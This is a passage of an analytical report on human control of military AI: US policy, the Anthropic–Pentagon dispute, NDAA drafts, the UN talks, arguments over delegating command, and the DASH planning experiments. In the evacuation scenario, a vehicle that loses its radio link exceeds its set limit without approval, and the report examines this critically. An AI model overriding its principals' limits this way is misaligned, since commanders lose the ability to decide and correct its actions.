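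The memorandum also bears on a dispute over whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its product. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wanted contract terms that would keep its technology out of fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. According to AP, Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. He then sought to label it a supply-chain risk, Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Anthropic sued. NDTV reports that the company argues the technology is not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. A maker may well know its product's failures better than the buyer does. The government argues that lawful authority over force runs through the constitutional chain of command, and that soldiers cannot depend on a tool that a company might restrict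 in the middle of a war. The memorandum takes the government's side. It requires agencies to ensure that nobody can disable or modify a military AI system without approval (Gokmen, 2026, *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise*), and it directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An army can also change suppliers, so it should not treat a supplier's terms as a lasting limit on what it may hand over to machines.

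### What Congress may add

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a fuller set of rules in June 2026, in its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act, the yearly law that sets military policy. The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the senior review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also make the phrase more definite by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene or terminate its action, and take manual control if it failed. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses.

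A strict reading of the rule on intervention would forbid a drone that goes on to attack after jamming has cut its radio link, but under a looser reading, a timer that makes the drone abort its attack might be enough. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was not trying to hold autonomous weapons back.

None of this is law yet. In July, the Senate failed to open debate on the bill, by 50 votes to 46, and eight days later the House passed its version, 219 to 206 (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The House version includes a programme for reporting AI incidents. Staff began reconciling the two texts in September. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), the bill was likely to pass but probably would not reach a floor vote before December, and the hardest points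 were total spending and the conflict with Iran. On 1 December, members were still trying to add provisions on chip exports (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors must start again with Democrats controlling both chambers.

According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the Pentagon plans to start a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, and the officials in charge wrote in November that the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act.

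### Britain, China and Russia

Britain's position is close to the American one. Its defence ministry's 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement may mean supervising the system in real time or setting its limits beforehand. Like the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", the British wording leaves the amount of involvement to be decided case by case.

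China has supported in principle a ban on a very narrow class of autonomous weapons. Its 2018 and 2022 papers to the UN talks described unacceptable weapons by five features: they are lethal, they operate without human intervention through the whole task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, and a weapon that people could switch off would seem to fall outside the description, which would leave China free to build most of what its rivals are building.

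Russia has argued in its papers to the talks that existing law is enough. It accepts that people should keep control over autonomous weapons but wants each state to choose how. None of these texts contains a promise to require human approval for each strike, so they give US planners no basis for expecting it from an opponent.

### The Geneva talks

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a new rule. They held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, after more than ten years of these talks.

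Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. According to Khaama Press, about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The ICRC wanted to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

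The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the compromise a significant achievement and said a binding agreement remained possible, Anews reports. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and pointed to a recent resolution in which 163 states asked for negotiations.

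The result gives armies little to plan around before 2028. Even then, the states that opposed a treaty could block it or decline to join. Its supporters could negotiate one elsewhere, as other states did over landmines and cluster bombs, but that treaty would bind only the states that signed it. The ICRC's distinction between weapons that target people and weapons that target equipment is still relevant, because Directive 3000.09 already uses a similar one in its exemptions.

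### Nuclear weapons

The great powers have come closest to agreement on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use them. The statement is political, has no means of verification, and covers only the decision itself. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022, promising to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use.

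"Informing" is the important word because a president with minutes to respond to a reported missile attack depends on whatever identified the attack, just as the commander at the river depended on a shortlist of three vehicles.

US law does not yet bar AI from decisions to use nuclear weapons. The defence authorisation act for 2025 only made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The Senate committee's draft for 2027 would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit, as the Arms Control Association notes.

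### Sorting the decisions

A staff can sort its own list by asking three questions about each decision, in this order.

1. Does a treaty, custom or statute require a person to make this judgement? If so, the decision is reserved by law. If states disagree about how far the duty reaches, the staff should record the disagreement too.
2. If not, does a directive, a doctrine or the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may fire) give the decision to a person, or set conditions on giving it to a machine? Then it is reserved by policy, and the staff should write down who can change the policy and when the next review is due.
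3. If neither applies, the decision is open, and evidence about performance can settle it.

The table applies these questions to the river crossing, for a US brigade under the published rules.

| Decision | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Where to send the scout drones | Open | The drones are unarmed |
| 2. Real vehicles or decoys | Open | Software may analyse, but whoever orders a strike must still verify the target as far as feasible |
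| 3. Which site to bridge | Policy | Army doctrine leaves the choice to the commander |
| 4. When to start | Policy | As for 3 |
| 5. Which position to strike first | Policy | Software may rank targets; a weapon that selects its own normally needs senior review |
| 6. Whether to permit the strike | Law | A person must judge distinction and proportionality; states dispute whether one judgement can cover many targets |
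| 7. How to shift the smoke | Open | No rule gives it to a person |
| 8. Which drone to shoot down first | Policy | A supervised weapon may choose, without senior review if it is defending crewed vehicles or a base |
| 9. How to hold the bridge in line | Open | No rule gives it to a person |
| 10. Ambulances or fuel trucks | Open | The law requires care for the wounded, but not that a person set the order of traffic |
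| 11. Whether the bridge can reopen | Open | No rule gives it to a person |
| 12. Whether to call the crossing off | Policy | As for 3 |

Law clearly reserves only one of the twelve functions for people, and the scope of that requirement is disputed. It does not clearly reserve entry 10, although that decision may determine whether a wounded soldier lives, so an army that wants a person to make it will have to write its own rule.

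The five entries under policy need the most care. The directive is reviewed every year, so the rule behind entries 5 and 8 could change more than a dozen times before 2040. A staff should test machines on these decisions now, while a person still has to make them, so that it has test results to use if the rule is relaxed. It should also keep training people to make these decisions, in case a later government tightens the rule again.

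## Whether command can be delegated to a machine

Three of the decisions at the river belong to the commander only because Army doctrine assigns them to that role: which site to bridge, when to start, and whether to call off the crossing. The Army could rewrite that doctrine, but whether it should depends partly on whether a machine could do what a commander does.

A machine cannot command under the Army's definition, because command includes responsibility for the result and no court can try a program. But software could still choose the site, the hour and when to give up, while a colonel signed the orders and took the blame. The dispute is about whether a machine could make such choices well and, if it could, whether an army should let it. Writers have taken four main positions, some of which are compatible, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow has helped to make the case for two of them.

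### Command as judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means using available information to fill in what is missing, which includes recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting where it will go. Judgement means deciding what is worth having and what to give up for it. Their argument comes from economics. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and want more butter to go with it. In the same way, when machines make prediction easier, armies will use more predictions and will need someone to judge which ones are worth acting on.

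Suppose software estimates that bridging the northern site would cause forty casualties and open the road by noon, while bridging the southern site would cause ten and open it tomorrow evening. Even if both estimates are perfect, which site is better depends on how badly the division needs the road at noon and how many lives the time is worth.

Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that people can sometimes make the judgement in advance. If a commander can write down exactly what to do in each condition, a machine can apply the rule thousands of times. How far an army can automate a task depends on how much good data it has and how easily someone can define the judgement. The table shows the four combinations of data and judgement, with examples from the river.

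| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgement easy to define** | Machines have the advantage: holding the floating bridge in line | Automation is risky: telling real vehicles from a new kind of decoy |
| **Judgement hard to define** | People and machines work together: choosing between two bridging sites | People have the advantage: deciding whether to call the crossing off |

Goldfarb and Lindsay give logistics as an example of the top left box. But the queue of ambulances and fuel trucks belongs in the bottom left, because someone still has to decide whose need comes first, even with excellent data on the patients and the fuel tanks.

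In war, they argue, data is usually poor and judgement usually hard, so armies that rely more on AI will need people more. The enemy makes both problems worse. Once a machine can solve a problem well, a clever opponent will change it by inventing tactics, corrupting the data or presenting targets that are morally awkward to attack. *The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay, 2024) places the hardest judgements with governments, which decide what is worth killing and dying for.

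Hunter and Bowen (2024) argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* that machine learning cannot do the reasoning that command requires. In their account, machine learning is inductive, so it predicts the next case from past ones. Command needs abduction, usually understood as reasoning from a puzzling fact to the explanation that would best account for it. If enemy vehicles across a river fall silent at dusk, the enemy may have withdrawn, may have run out of fuel, or may be waiting for boats to cross. A commander has to think of these explanations before weighing them, and the true one may have no precedent. Hunter and Bowen hold that this is a limit of logic, which no amount of data or computing power will overcome.

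A third version goes back to Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist of war. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) defend what Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to see the decisive point quickly when reports are incomplete or contradictory. Clausewitz thought this ability was partly a gift, but that officers also developed it by making decisions themselves. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's main worry is therefore that even an accurate machine adviser may leave an army with commanders who have had little practice at deciding.

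### Mathematics, poker and a deceiving enemy

The claim that machines can only repeat learned patterns has become much harder to defend. In July 2025 an advanced version of Google's Gemini model earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems. The contest sets new problems each year, so the model could not just copy known proofs. By 2026 AI systems were also proving conjectures that had been open for decades. Finding a proof involves guessing intermediate claims from which the result would follow and then testing them, which looks a good deal like abduction. Hunter and Bowen may still be right about command, but their conclusion can no longer rest on a claim about what kinds of logic machines can use.

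Machines have also become useful planners. In the US Air Force's DASH experiments, software produced courses of action faster than officers did. So Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, which builds on Hunter and Bowen, goes too far in arguing that generative AI will by design inhibit novel recommendations.

Success in mathematics may not carry over to battle, because a system working on a proof can try a million steps, check them and discard the bad ones without harming anyone. If the brigade crosses at the northern site, nobody learns what would have happened at the southern one, and a bad guess kills people before anyone can discard it. An army can let the machine practise in a simulation instead, but the machine then learns to win under the simulation's rules, including any that its designers got wrong.

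Commanders, unlike mathematicians studying prime numbers, also face enemies who try to mislead them. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, from the Australian Army's research centre, argues that most AI uses methods designed for a single decision-maker, so it is poorly suited to a setting with both teammates and enemies. It proposes building on game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose.

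Machines can cope with some kinds of deception. In 2019 Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat professionals at six-player poker, which involves frequent bluffing. But every poker player knows which cards are in the deck and what counts as winning. An enemy at the river can build a decoy that nobody has seen before, or send false radio traffic for weeks so that the software learns to associate a certain pattern with retreat.

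Experienced people fall for such tricks too. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment, double agents and false radio traffic to persuade German commanders that the main landing in France would come near Calais, and the Germans went on believing it after the troops had landed in Normandy. It would be unfair to require a machine to see through deceptions like this. A better reason for caution is that a trick that fools one program may fool every headquarters that runs it, while human commanders have to be fooled one at a time. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat warn that shared models reduce the variety of thinking an army needs to notice a surprise.

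Goldfarb and Lindsay's narrow sense of judgement is the part of the position that holds up best. Even if a machine could predict the results of each crossing better than any officer, someone would still have to decide how many lives a morning is worth. But the line between prediction and judgement is hard to maintain in practice. Johnson (2022) expects it to blur as machines do more of the analysis on which people base decisions, and Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, argues that AI-enabled command systems spread the thinking across people and machines. Software could also use a commander's past choices to estimate how many lives that commander would think a morning is worth. Even an accurate estimate wouldn't settle who has the right to decide, and so whether anyone should act on it without asking the commander.

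### Someone to answer for it, and someone to refuse

In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. The platoon's snipers reported movement and its machine-gunners confirmed it, so Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

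Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, concludes that people must keep lethal decisions in close ground combat because AI computes and does not judge. On accuracy, the story Ramos tells is evidence against this conclusion, because human judgement failed and Ramos grants that software which combined the sensor reports and flagged contradictions might have helped. The story is much better evidence for the view that someone must answer for killing, however good the machines become.

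Sparrow gave this view its best-known form in a 2007 article called *Killer Robots*. He argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, and the more it learns for itself, the less they could have foreseen. The machine chose the target, not the officer who sent it out, but punishing a machine is meaningless. Sparrow concluded that using the weapon is wrong if none of the three can fairly take the blame.

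In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger, that institutions will blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argued, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, even if they had little control over what happened. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

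An army could satisfy the letter of Sparrow's demand and still create Elish's problem. For example, it could require a lieutenant to approve every shot at the drones over the bridge, with ten seconds for each. The lieutenant would be on record as responsible for every shot but would have had little chance to prevent a mistake. Anyone who holds this position seriously must also require that the responsible person have enough information and time to form a view, and the power to say no.

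Soldiers' ability to refuse orders is also valuable. During the My Lai massacre in 1968, Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between US soldiers and Vietnamese villagers and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked. In an army made up of people, many individuals are in a position to refuse. Engineers can also program a machine to refuse unlawful orders, and it might do so more consistently than frightened soldiers. Most of the soldiers at My Lai did not refuse. But whoever controls the software could remove the rule from every vehicle overnight, without persuading any soldiers.

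Critics reply that no gap in responsibility exists. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, point out that a chain of human decisions always leads up to the use of a weapon. An inquiry can examine those decisions, but in a long chain it may find many people who each made a small and reasonable choice, and no one clearly to blame. Armies already hold commanders responsible for what their subordinates do, but the subordinate usually answers for it too. If a machine replaces the sergeant who fires, only the captain who gave the order is left to answer for it.

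A harder objection is that if a machine made fewer mistakes than people, an army that insisted on human decisions would accept extra deaths so that somebody could answer for them. The families of the dead might not accept that reason. Defenders of human decisions can reply that officers take more care when they expect to answer for their decisions, which saves lives later. That may be true, but it needs evidence about how officers behave.

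### Machines that direct people

Paul Scharre, a writer on military technology, popularised the "centaur" as a picture of people and machines fighting together, with a human head directing a more powerful body. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect that in many parts of war AI will instead direct people, who will do the physical work. They compare this to a minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body.

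"Minotaurs, Not Centaurs" argues that software has become good at many kinds of thinking faster than robots have become good at moving about and handling things. In Amazon's warehouses, algorithms tell workers which items to fetch and where to find them. On land, machines can increasingly identify and rank targets, while hauling ammunition, digging positions and clearing buildings still take people. A gun crew that loads and fires at whatever the software selects is already part of a minotaur, a team in which machines direct humans.

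A machine can end up in command without anyone appointing it commander. A soldier's headset offers advice, and the advice is usually right because the software draws on sensors that the soldier can't see. After a while, a soldier who ignores it puts the rest of the squad at risk. Eventually, Sparrow and Henschke argue, the advice will have the force of an order. They suspect that this has already happened with some automatic guns that defend ships and bases, whose operators are unlikely to overrule them.

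There are serious moral arguments for using minotaurs. A system that tracks every friendly platoon could prevent mistakes like the one Ramos describes. Commanders have a duty not to expose their soldiers to needless danger, and faster targeting reduces that danger by giving the enemy less time to shoot. If minotaurs beat centaurs, a country fighting for a just cause has a strong reason to use them.

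A 2023 forecast by Lieutenant General Ross Coffman, then deputy commander of Army Futures Command, comes close to this. He predicted a "flip" by 2040, AUSA reported, in which soldiers would work to get machines into a good position, much as a handler brings a working dog to where only the dog can do the job. But Coffman did not want to hand over authority: "I don't want the machine deciding what it does." Supporting machines this way may be hard to separate from handing them authority. If a platoon exists to put a machine where it is most useful, where the platoon goes will depend largely on what the machine needs.

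The same problem gets worse at higher levels of command. An article in War on the Rocks discusses the possibility that commanders could become agents of an AI's "possibly brilliant but incomprehensible strategies". A commander who can't understand a plan can't tell whether it is brilliant, flawed or based on data the enemy has corrupted.

Sparrow and Henschke raise the main moral objections themselves. A machine might waste soldiers' lives, but they think evidence could eventually settle that worry. An objection they draw from Immanuel Kant is harder to answer: people should never be treated as mere tools, and a machine cannot show them the respect they are owed. They also consider the idea that power is arbitrary when whoever holds it cannot give and listen to reasons. They answer that human generals send people to die too, and that soldiers consent to this when they enlist, but they still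 find something wrong in letting a machine do it.

Their answer overlooks part of what soldiers consent to, which is command by people they can question. A sergeant can tell a captain that an order makes no sense, and the captain can change it or explain it. Soldiers may also dislike taking orders from machines. Hepworth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Paul Lushenko and Sparrow in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where people directed the machines than in teams where machines directed the people. An army that ignored this preference could have more trouble recruiting, which would offset some of the benefit of faster decisions.

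Total deaths would not necessarily fall either. Lindsay argues that an enemy facing automated forces can't tell whether its opponent is strong or just unwilling to suffer losses, and may attack civilians to find out. Lindsay cites evidence that militants under drone attack carried out more attacks on civilians. The argument applies less to minotaurs than to robot armies, because a minotaur's soldiers are still in danger.

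*Neocentaur* uses the term "minotaur drift" for a machine's slide from advising people to directing them. It would rule this out at the strategic level and permit it at lower levels only by deliberate decision. That is sensible even for those who favor machine direction, because an officer should have ordered any arrangement in which software directs soldiers and should know when it ends.

### Commanding without controlling

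Hepworth and colleagues think the debate has concentrated on control when it should have concentrated on command. Under the usual standard of meaningful human control, a person watches what the machine does and can step in. This supervision requires a working radio link, which the enemy will try to jam, and it sacrifices much of the speed the army bought the machine for. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, in which the commander sets the purpose and the limits, and the machine works out how to achieve the purpose within them.

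This is mission command with a machine as the subordinate. Hepworth and colleagues go through its principles and conclude that a machine can work from a commander's intent, carry out mission orders, accept risk and show initiative within bounds. They make an exception for mutual trust, because a commander can have confidence in a vehicle but the vehicle does not trust the commander.

A fictional casualty evacuation illustrates the idea. Enemy fire leaves a soldier unconscious and in need of surgery, and air defences in the area rule out a helicopter. The commander chooses an uncrewed ground vehicle, which offers three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, the slowest is well hidden but steep, and the middle one runs under trees. The commander picks the middle route and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report at once if its risk of detection rises above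 normal limits. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

The trail is dusty, so the vehicle slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 or 3 per cent, and the commander agrees. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to send a message but can't, because it is in a radio dead zone. It takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about this when the vehicle is already partway round, and approves. The soldier reaches the hospital alive.

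Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as disciplined initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is. A good human driver would have done the same. But the 5 per cent limit stopped constraining the vehicle just when nobody could enforce it. Because a radio failed, the vehicle went from asking for approval (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale) to acting first and reporting afterwards (level 7), so the commander's approval came too late to be a decision.

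Now suppose the vehicle carries missiles and has orders to hunt rocket launchers inside a box two kilometres wide. It loses its link and detects a launcher just outside the box, within range of the bridge. Destroying the launcher would serve the commander's intent, but the attack would fall in an area where the commander never considered who might be living. Directive 3000.09 directs designers to make such a weapon stop or seek further input, so the rule that makes the ambulance useful would be unacceptable here. *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making*, a research review, treats the question of whether a weapon may act alone once communications fail as the most acute problem of its kind in any field.

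An army could deal with part of this by writing two kinds of limit into the order. The machine may break a soft limit, such as a maximum journey time, if it cannot contact anyone and the purpose requires it. It may never break a hard limit, such as the boundary of an area or a ban on attacking people, even if the mission will otherwise fail. Deciding which limits are soft and which are hard is a command decision that the commander has to make in advance.

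A second difficulty is that carrying out an intent means interpreting it. The commander in the story wanted to save the soldier, stay hidden and avoid delay, and those aims conflicted once the tree blocked the trail. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, think a soldier could give intent to a swarm of drones if they shared enough reference points. Officers build these through years of map exercises and wargames, so Jensen and Kwon want the Army to record such experience as data for machines. This might work for familiar situations, but an army relies on intent most when the situation is unfamiliar.

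The model also demands a lot of commanders. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that choosing what to delegate, and within what limits, depends on a commander's honest view of how much she can handle herself, and that general rules cannot replace that self-assessment. This seems right about the best commanders. But an army also has tired and overconfident commanders, so it needs a minimum set of limits that no commander may relax.

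Hepworth and colleagues are not clear enough about responsibility. They want people to remain accountable, but they also assign accountability to the whole unit. That departs from the US Army's rule that command belongs to one person, and Elish's cases suggest why the rule matters. If a whole unit is responsible for the detour, an inquiry may blame whoever was holding the radio.

### Evidence that would change minds

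An army could test the claim that machines cannot cope with a deceiving enemy by having a human staff and a machine fight the same opponents through many rounds of a large exercise. The opponents would need to know how the software works, be free to invent new tricks between rounds, and really want to win. If the machine coped with unfamiliar tricks as well as the human staff did, Hunter and Bowen's case would be seriously weakened. If it won the first rounds but lost badly once its opponents had studied it, that would seriously weaken the hope that success in mathematics carries over to war.

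Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument needs a different test, because it depends on how often people can define their judgements beforehand. Researchers could ask commanders to write down before an exercise how they would trade casualties against time, then compare this with their decisions during the exercise. If commanders mostly kept to what they had written, machines could take over more than Goldfarb and Lindsay expect.

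Researchers should compare minotaurs, teams in which soldiers take orders from software, with similar soldiers who have the same equipment but only take advice from it. They would count casualties and friendly fire in both groups, and should plant some bad instructions to see who follows them. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that armies should judge how well people and machines work together as well as how reliable the model is, and a trial like this would measure both.

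To test meaningful human command of an autonomous vehicle, such as one evacuating a patient, an army should cut the radio link between the vehicle and its commander. Afterwards it can show the commander the information the vehicle had when it chose its route and ask what it should have done, before revealing what it did. Commanders should answer before they learn the outcome, because if they already know that the patient lived, they will approve almost any detour.

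A machine's score will not persuade people who believe that a person must answer for killing. Some of their reasons are factual, though, and records of inquiries could show how often operators refuse and whether the people who could have prevented the harm are held responsible. If operators almost never refuse, and inquiries mostly punish whoever was nearest to the harm, putting a person in the loop achieves little of what people with this belief want. They would have to demand more time and information for the operator, or oppose the weapon altogether.

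## Planning and intelligence: comparing machines with staffs

Armed forces have published more direct comparisons of people and machines in planning than in any other part of command. In a US Air Force experiment in late 2025, the best program produced workable plans twice as often as the officers it competed with, in about a twentieth of the time. An army has to know exactly what the experimenters compared before it acts on such a figure.

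### A fair comparison

To find out whether software should draft its courses of action, the brigade at the river could write thirty crossing problems and give each one to a staff working alone, the software working alone, and a staff using the software. All three get the same maps, reports and deadline. Experienced planners who don't know how each plan was produced then score the plans against a standard the brigade set beforehand.

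The score of a staff using the software matters most, because that is the arrangement an army would field. It can't be predicted from the scores of the staff alone and the software alone, because the officers may catch the software's mistakes or may defer to it and pass them on.

Blind scoring takes some work because plans written with software often have a recognisable style, so someone has to put every plan into the same format first. Choosing the measure is harder. A plan is valid if the force could carry it out, with enough fuel for the aircraft and weapons that can reach their targets. A good plan also has to beat the enemy, and judges can't tell whether it would without testing it in a wargame against opponents who are trying to win.

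Practice and preparation can also distort the result. A staff that has just solved one problem by hand will probably solve the next one faster whatever tools it has, so half the staffs should start with the software. If engineers spent two weeks cleaning the data for their program, the brigade should either give the staff the cleaned data too or count the engineers' hours toward the program's time.

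### The DASH experiments

The Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) comes closest to such a test. In each two-week event, companies and a team of military programmers build tools for one step of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and weapons during an operation. Battle managers then try the tools in a simulated fight.

Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, describes the first event, held in Las Vegas in April 2025. Battle managers had to decide which actions, such as attack or resupply, were possible, permitted and desirable for something on the battlefield. They worked through one scenario unaided and then through similar ones with software tools, which cut their average decision time to a seventh. The software found three times as many valid solutions as the people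 had, with about the same error rate. Because everyone worked unaided first, practice may explain part of the gain in speed, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

In DASH 2, a few months later, staff and software matched weapons to targets. Staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in about eight seconds, Major General Robert Claude told reporters, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The software was therefore about 400 times as fast per option (0.8 seconds against 320) and about 120 times as fast at producing its complete set (8 seconds against 960). Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, quotes a third ratio, 16, from Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme. All three may be correct, since the ratio depends on what is being measured.

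Some of the software's plans would not have worked. The general described the errors as subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the official account by Henley, reports that the software was about as accurate as people and that a single change to one program would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. The two accounts are compatible if the people made about as many mistakes as the software.

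Checking uses up much of the time saved. If an officer needs two minutes to check an option, checking ten takes 20 minutes, which is longer than the staff took to write three. If the officer checks only three, the whole process takes a little over six minutes, and the advantage shrinks from 120-fold to less than threefold. Two of the companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem, too many to check by hand. The programs also ranked their solutions, which would determine what a commander saw, as it did with the three vehicles out of forty.

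DASH 3 required fuller plans, in which a bomber, for example, also needs refuelling, surveillance, and support against air defences. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that American, Canadian and British operators took around 19 minutes, and that evaluators rated 48 per cent of their options viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, making it more than 19 times as fast, and the best tool scored 97 per cent. The Air Force describes the software as "up to 90% faster", which would mean only ten times as fast if the figure refers to a 90 per cent cut in time.

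| Experiment | Comparison | Speed ratio | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, 2025 | People with software against people alone | 7 | Software's errors on a par with people's |
| DASH 2, 2025 | Software against people, per option | 400 | Accuracy on a par, some plans unworkable |
| DASH 2, 2025 | Software against people, per set of options | 120 | As above |
| DASH 3, 2025 | Software against people | More than 19 | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |
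| MASH, 2026 | People with software against people alone | 5 to 6, by one captain's account | No scores published |

### What limits the DASH 3 result

Ohlund described several of the experiment's limits himself in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers chose problems outside the operators' normal training, such as protecting a disabled, drifting warship, and deliberately put the operators under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and programs received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people forgot parts of it.

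The 48 per cent therefore measures how people perform on unfamiliar problems under pressure. It is weak evidence of how an expert staff performs at its usual work. But in war, tired and junior officers also face problems they have never trained for, so the score is a useful baseline as long as readers don't mistake it for the best that people can do.

The winning program benefited more from prepared data than the briefing suggests. Its makers had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for it. At the river, reports will arrive late and contradict one another, and the brigade will not have a fortnight to tidy them.

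The comparison also sets the best of seven teams' tools against typical people. If seven equally good tools each had an 80 per cent chance of getting any option right, and evaluators scored 25 options from each, the luckiest would typically score about 90 per cent. Luck of that size couldn't explain the gap between 48 and 97, but it could have raised the winner's score. The army should also ask for the middle tool's score and retest the winner on new problems.

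Organisers simulated the weather by announcing that an airfield had closed or a flight was late. The tools did not have to work with real weather data, although weather had caused the kind of error the general described in DASH 2.

Viability is also a modest standard. War on the Rocks explains it as whether a plan could work within constraints such as fuel and the make-up of the force. It does not measure whether the plan would have defeated an enemy. The Air Force's releases also do not mention blind scoring.

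Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model. If software did each step correctly 97 per cent of the time, its errors were independent and nobody caught them, about a third of the finished plans would contain a mistake. Human staffs also make errors at every step, but colleagues may notice them.

The result is impressive despite these limits, because a large part of planning is combining many constraints without forgetting any, and the best program did this far better than people under stress. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

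### Trials since DASH 3

In May 2026, at an event called MASH, the Air Force linked software from three companies. The first company's software identified possible actions, the second's matched weapons to them, and the third's built the courses of action. Before using the tools, Captain Adam Sochia's team needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking. A week later it could complete five or six in that time, Sochia said in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*.

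That ratio is close to the sevenfold gain in DASH 1 and far below the 120-fold or 400-fold gains in DASH 2. Both smaller figures include the work people did, so they are better guides to what a headquarters would gain. However, the MASH figure is one officer's impression after a week of practice, and Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the data analysis was still under way.

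The next DASH, in July 2026, again compared runs with and without the tools. This time software measured the process as it happened, and researchers analysed how hard the operators were working. The rules of engagement changed while the crews worked. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or accuracy. In it, Ohlund said the experiments were turning to ambiguous problems with trade-offs and no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to what a commander faces, but evaluators can't score them by checking fuel and range.

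The Army has tried similar software inside working divisions. In the Ivy Sting exercises in Colorado, the 4th Infantry Division trained models to search sensor data and nominate targets, and the commander decided whether to order a fire mission. Heininger (2025), in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, also reports a shortage of data and computing power near the front. Colonel Chris Anderson, who manages the Army's data and AI projects for command systems, said AI at the strategic level has almost no such constraints, but "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story". Unlike DASH, these exercises test whether the software fits a division's routine, but Heininger reports no comparison with an unaided staff.

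### Language models in war games

A plan can meet every fuel and range limit and still start a wider war. Researchers have used games to study how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, handle escalation and civilian harm.

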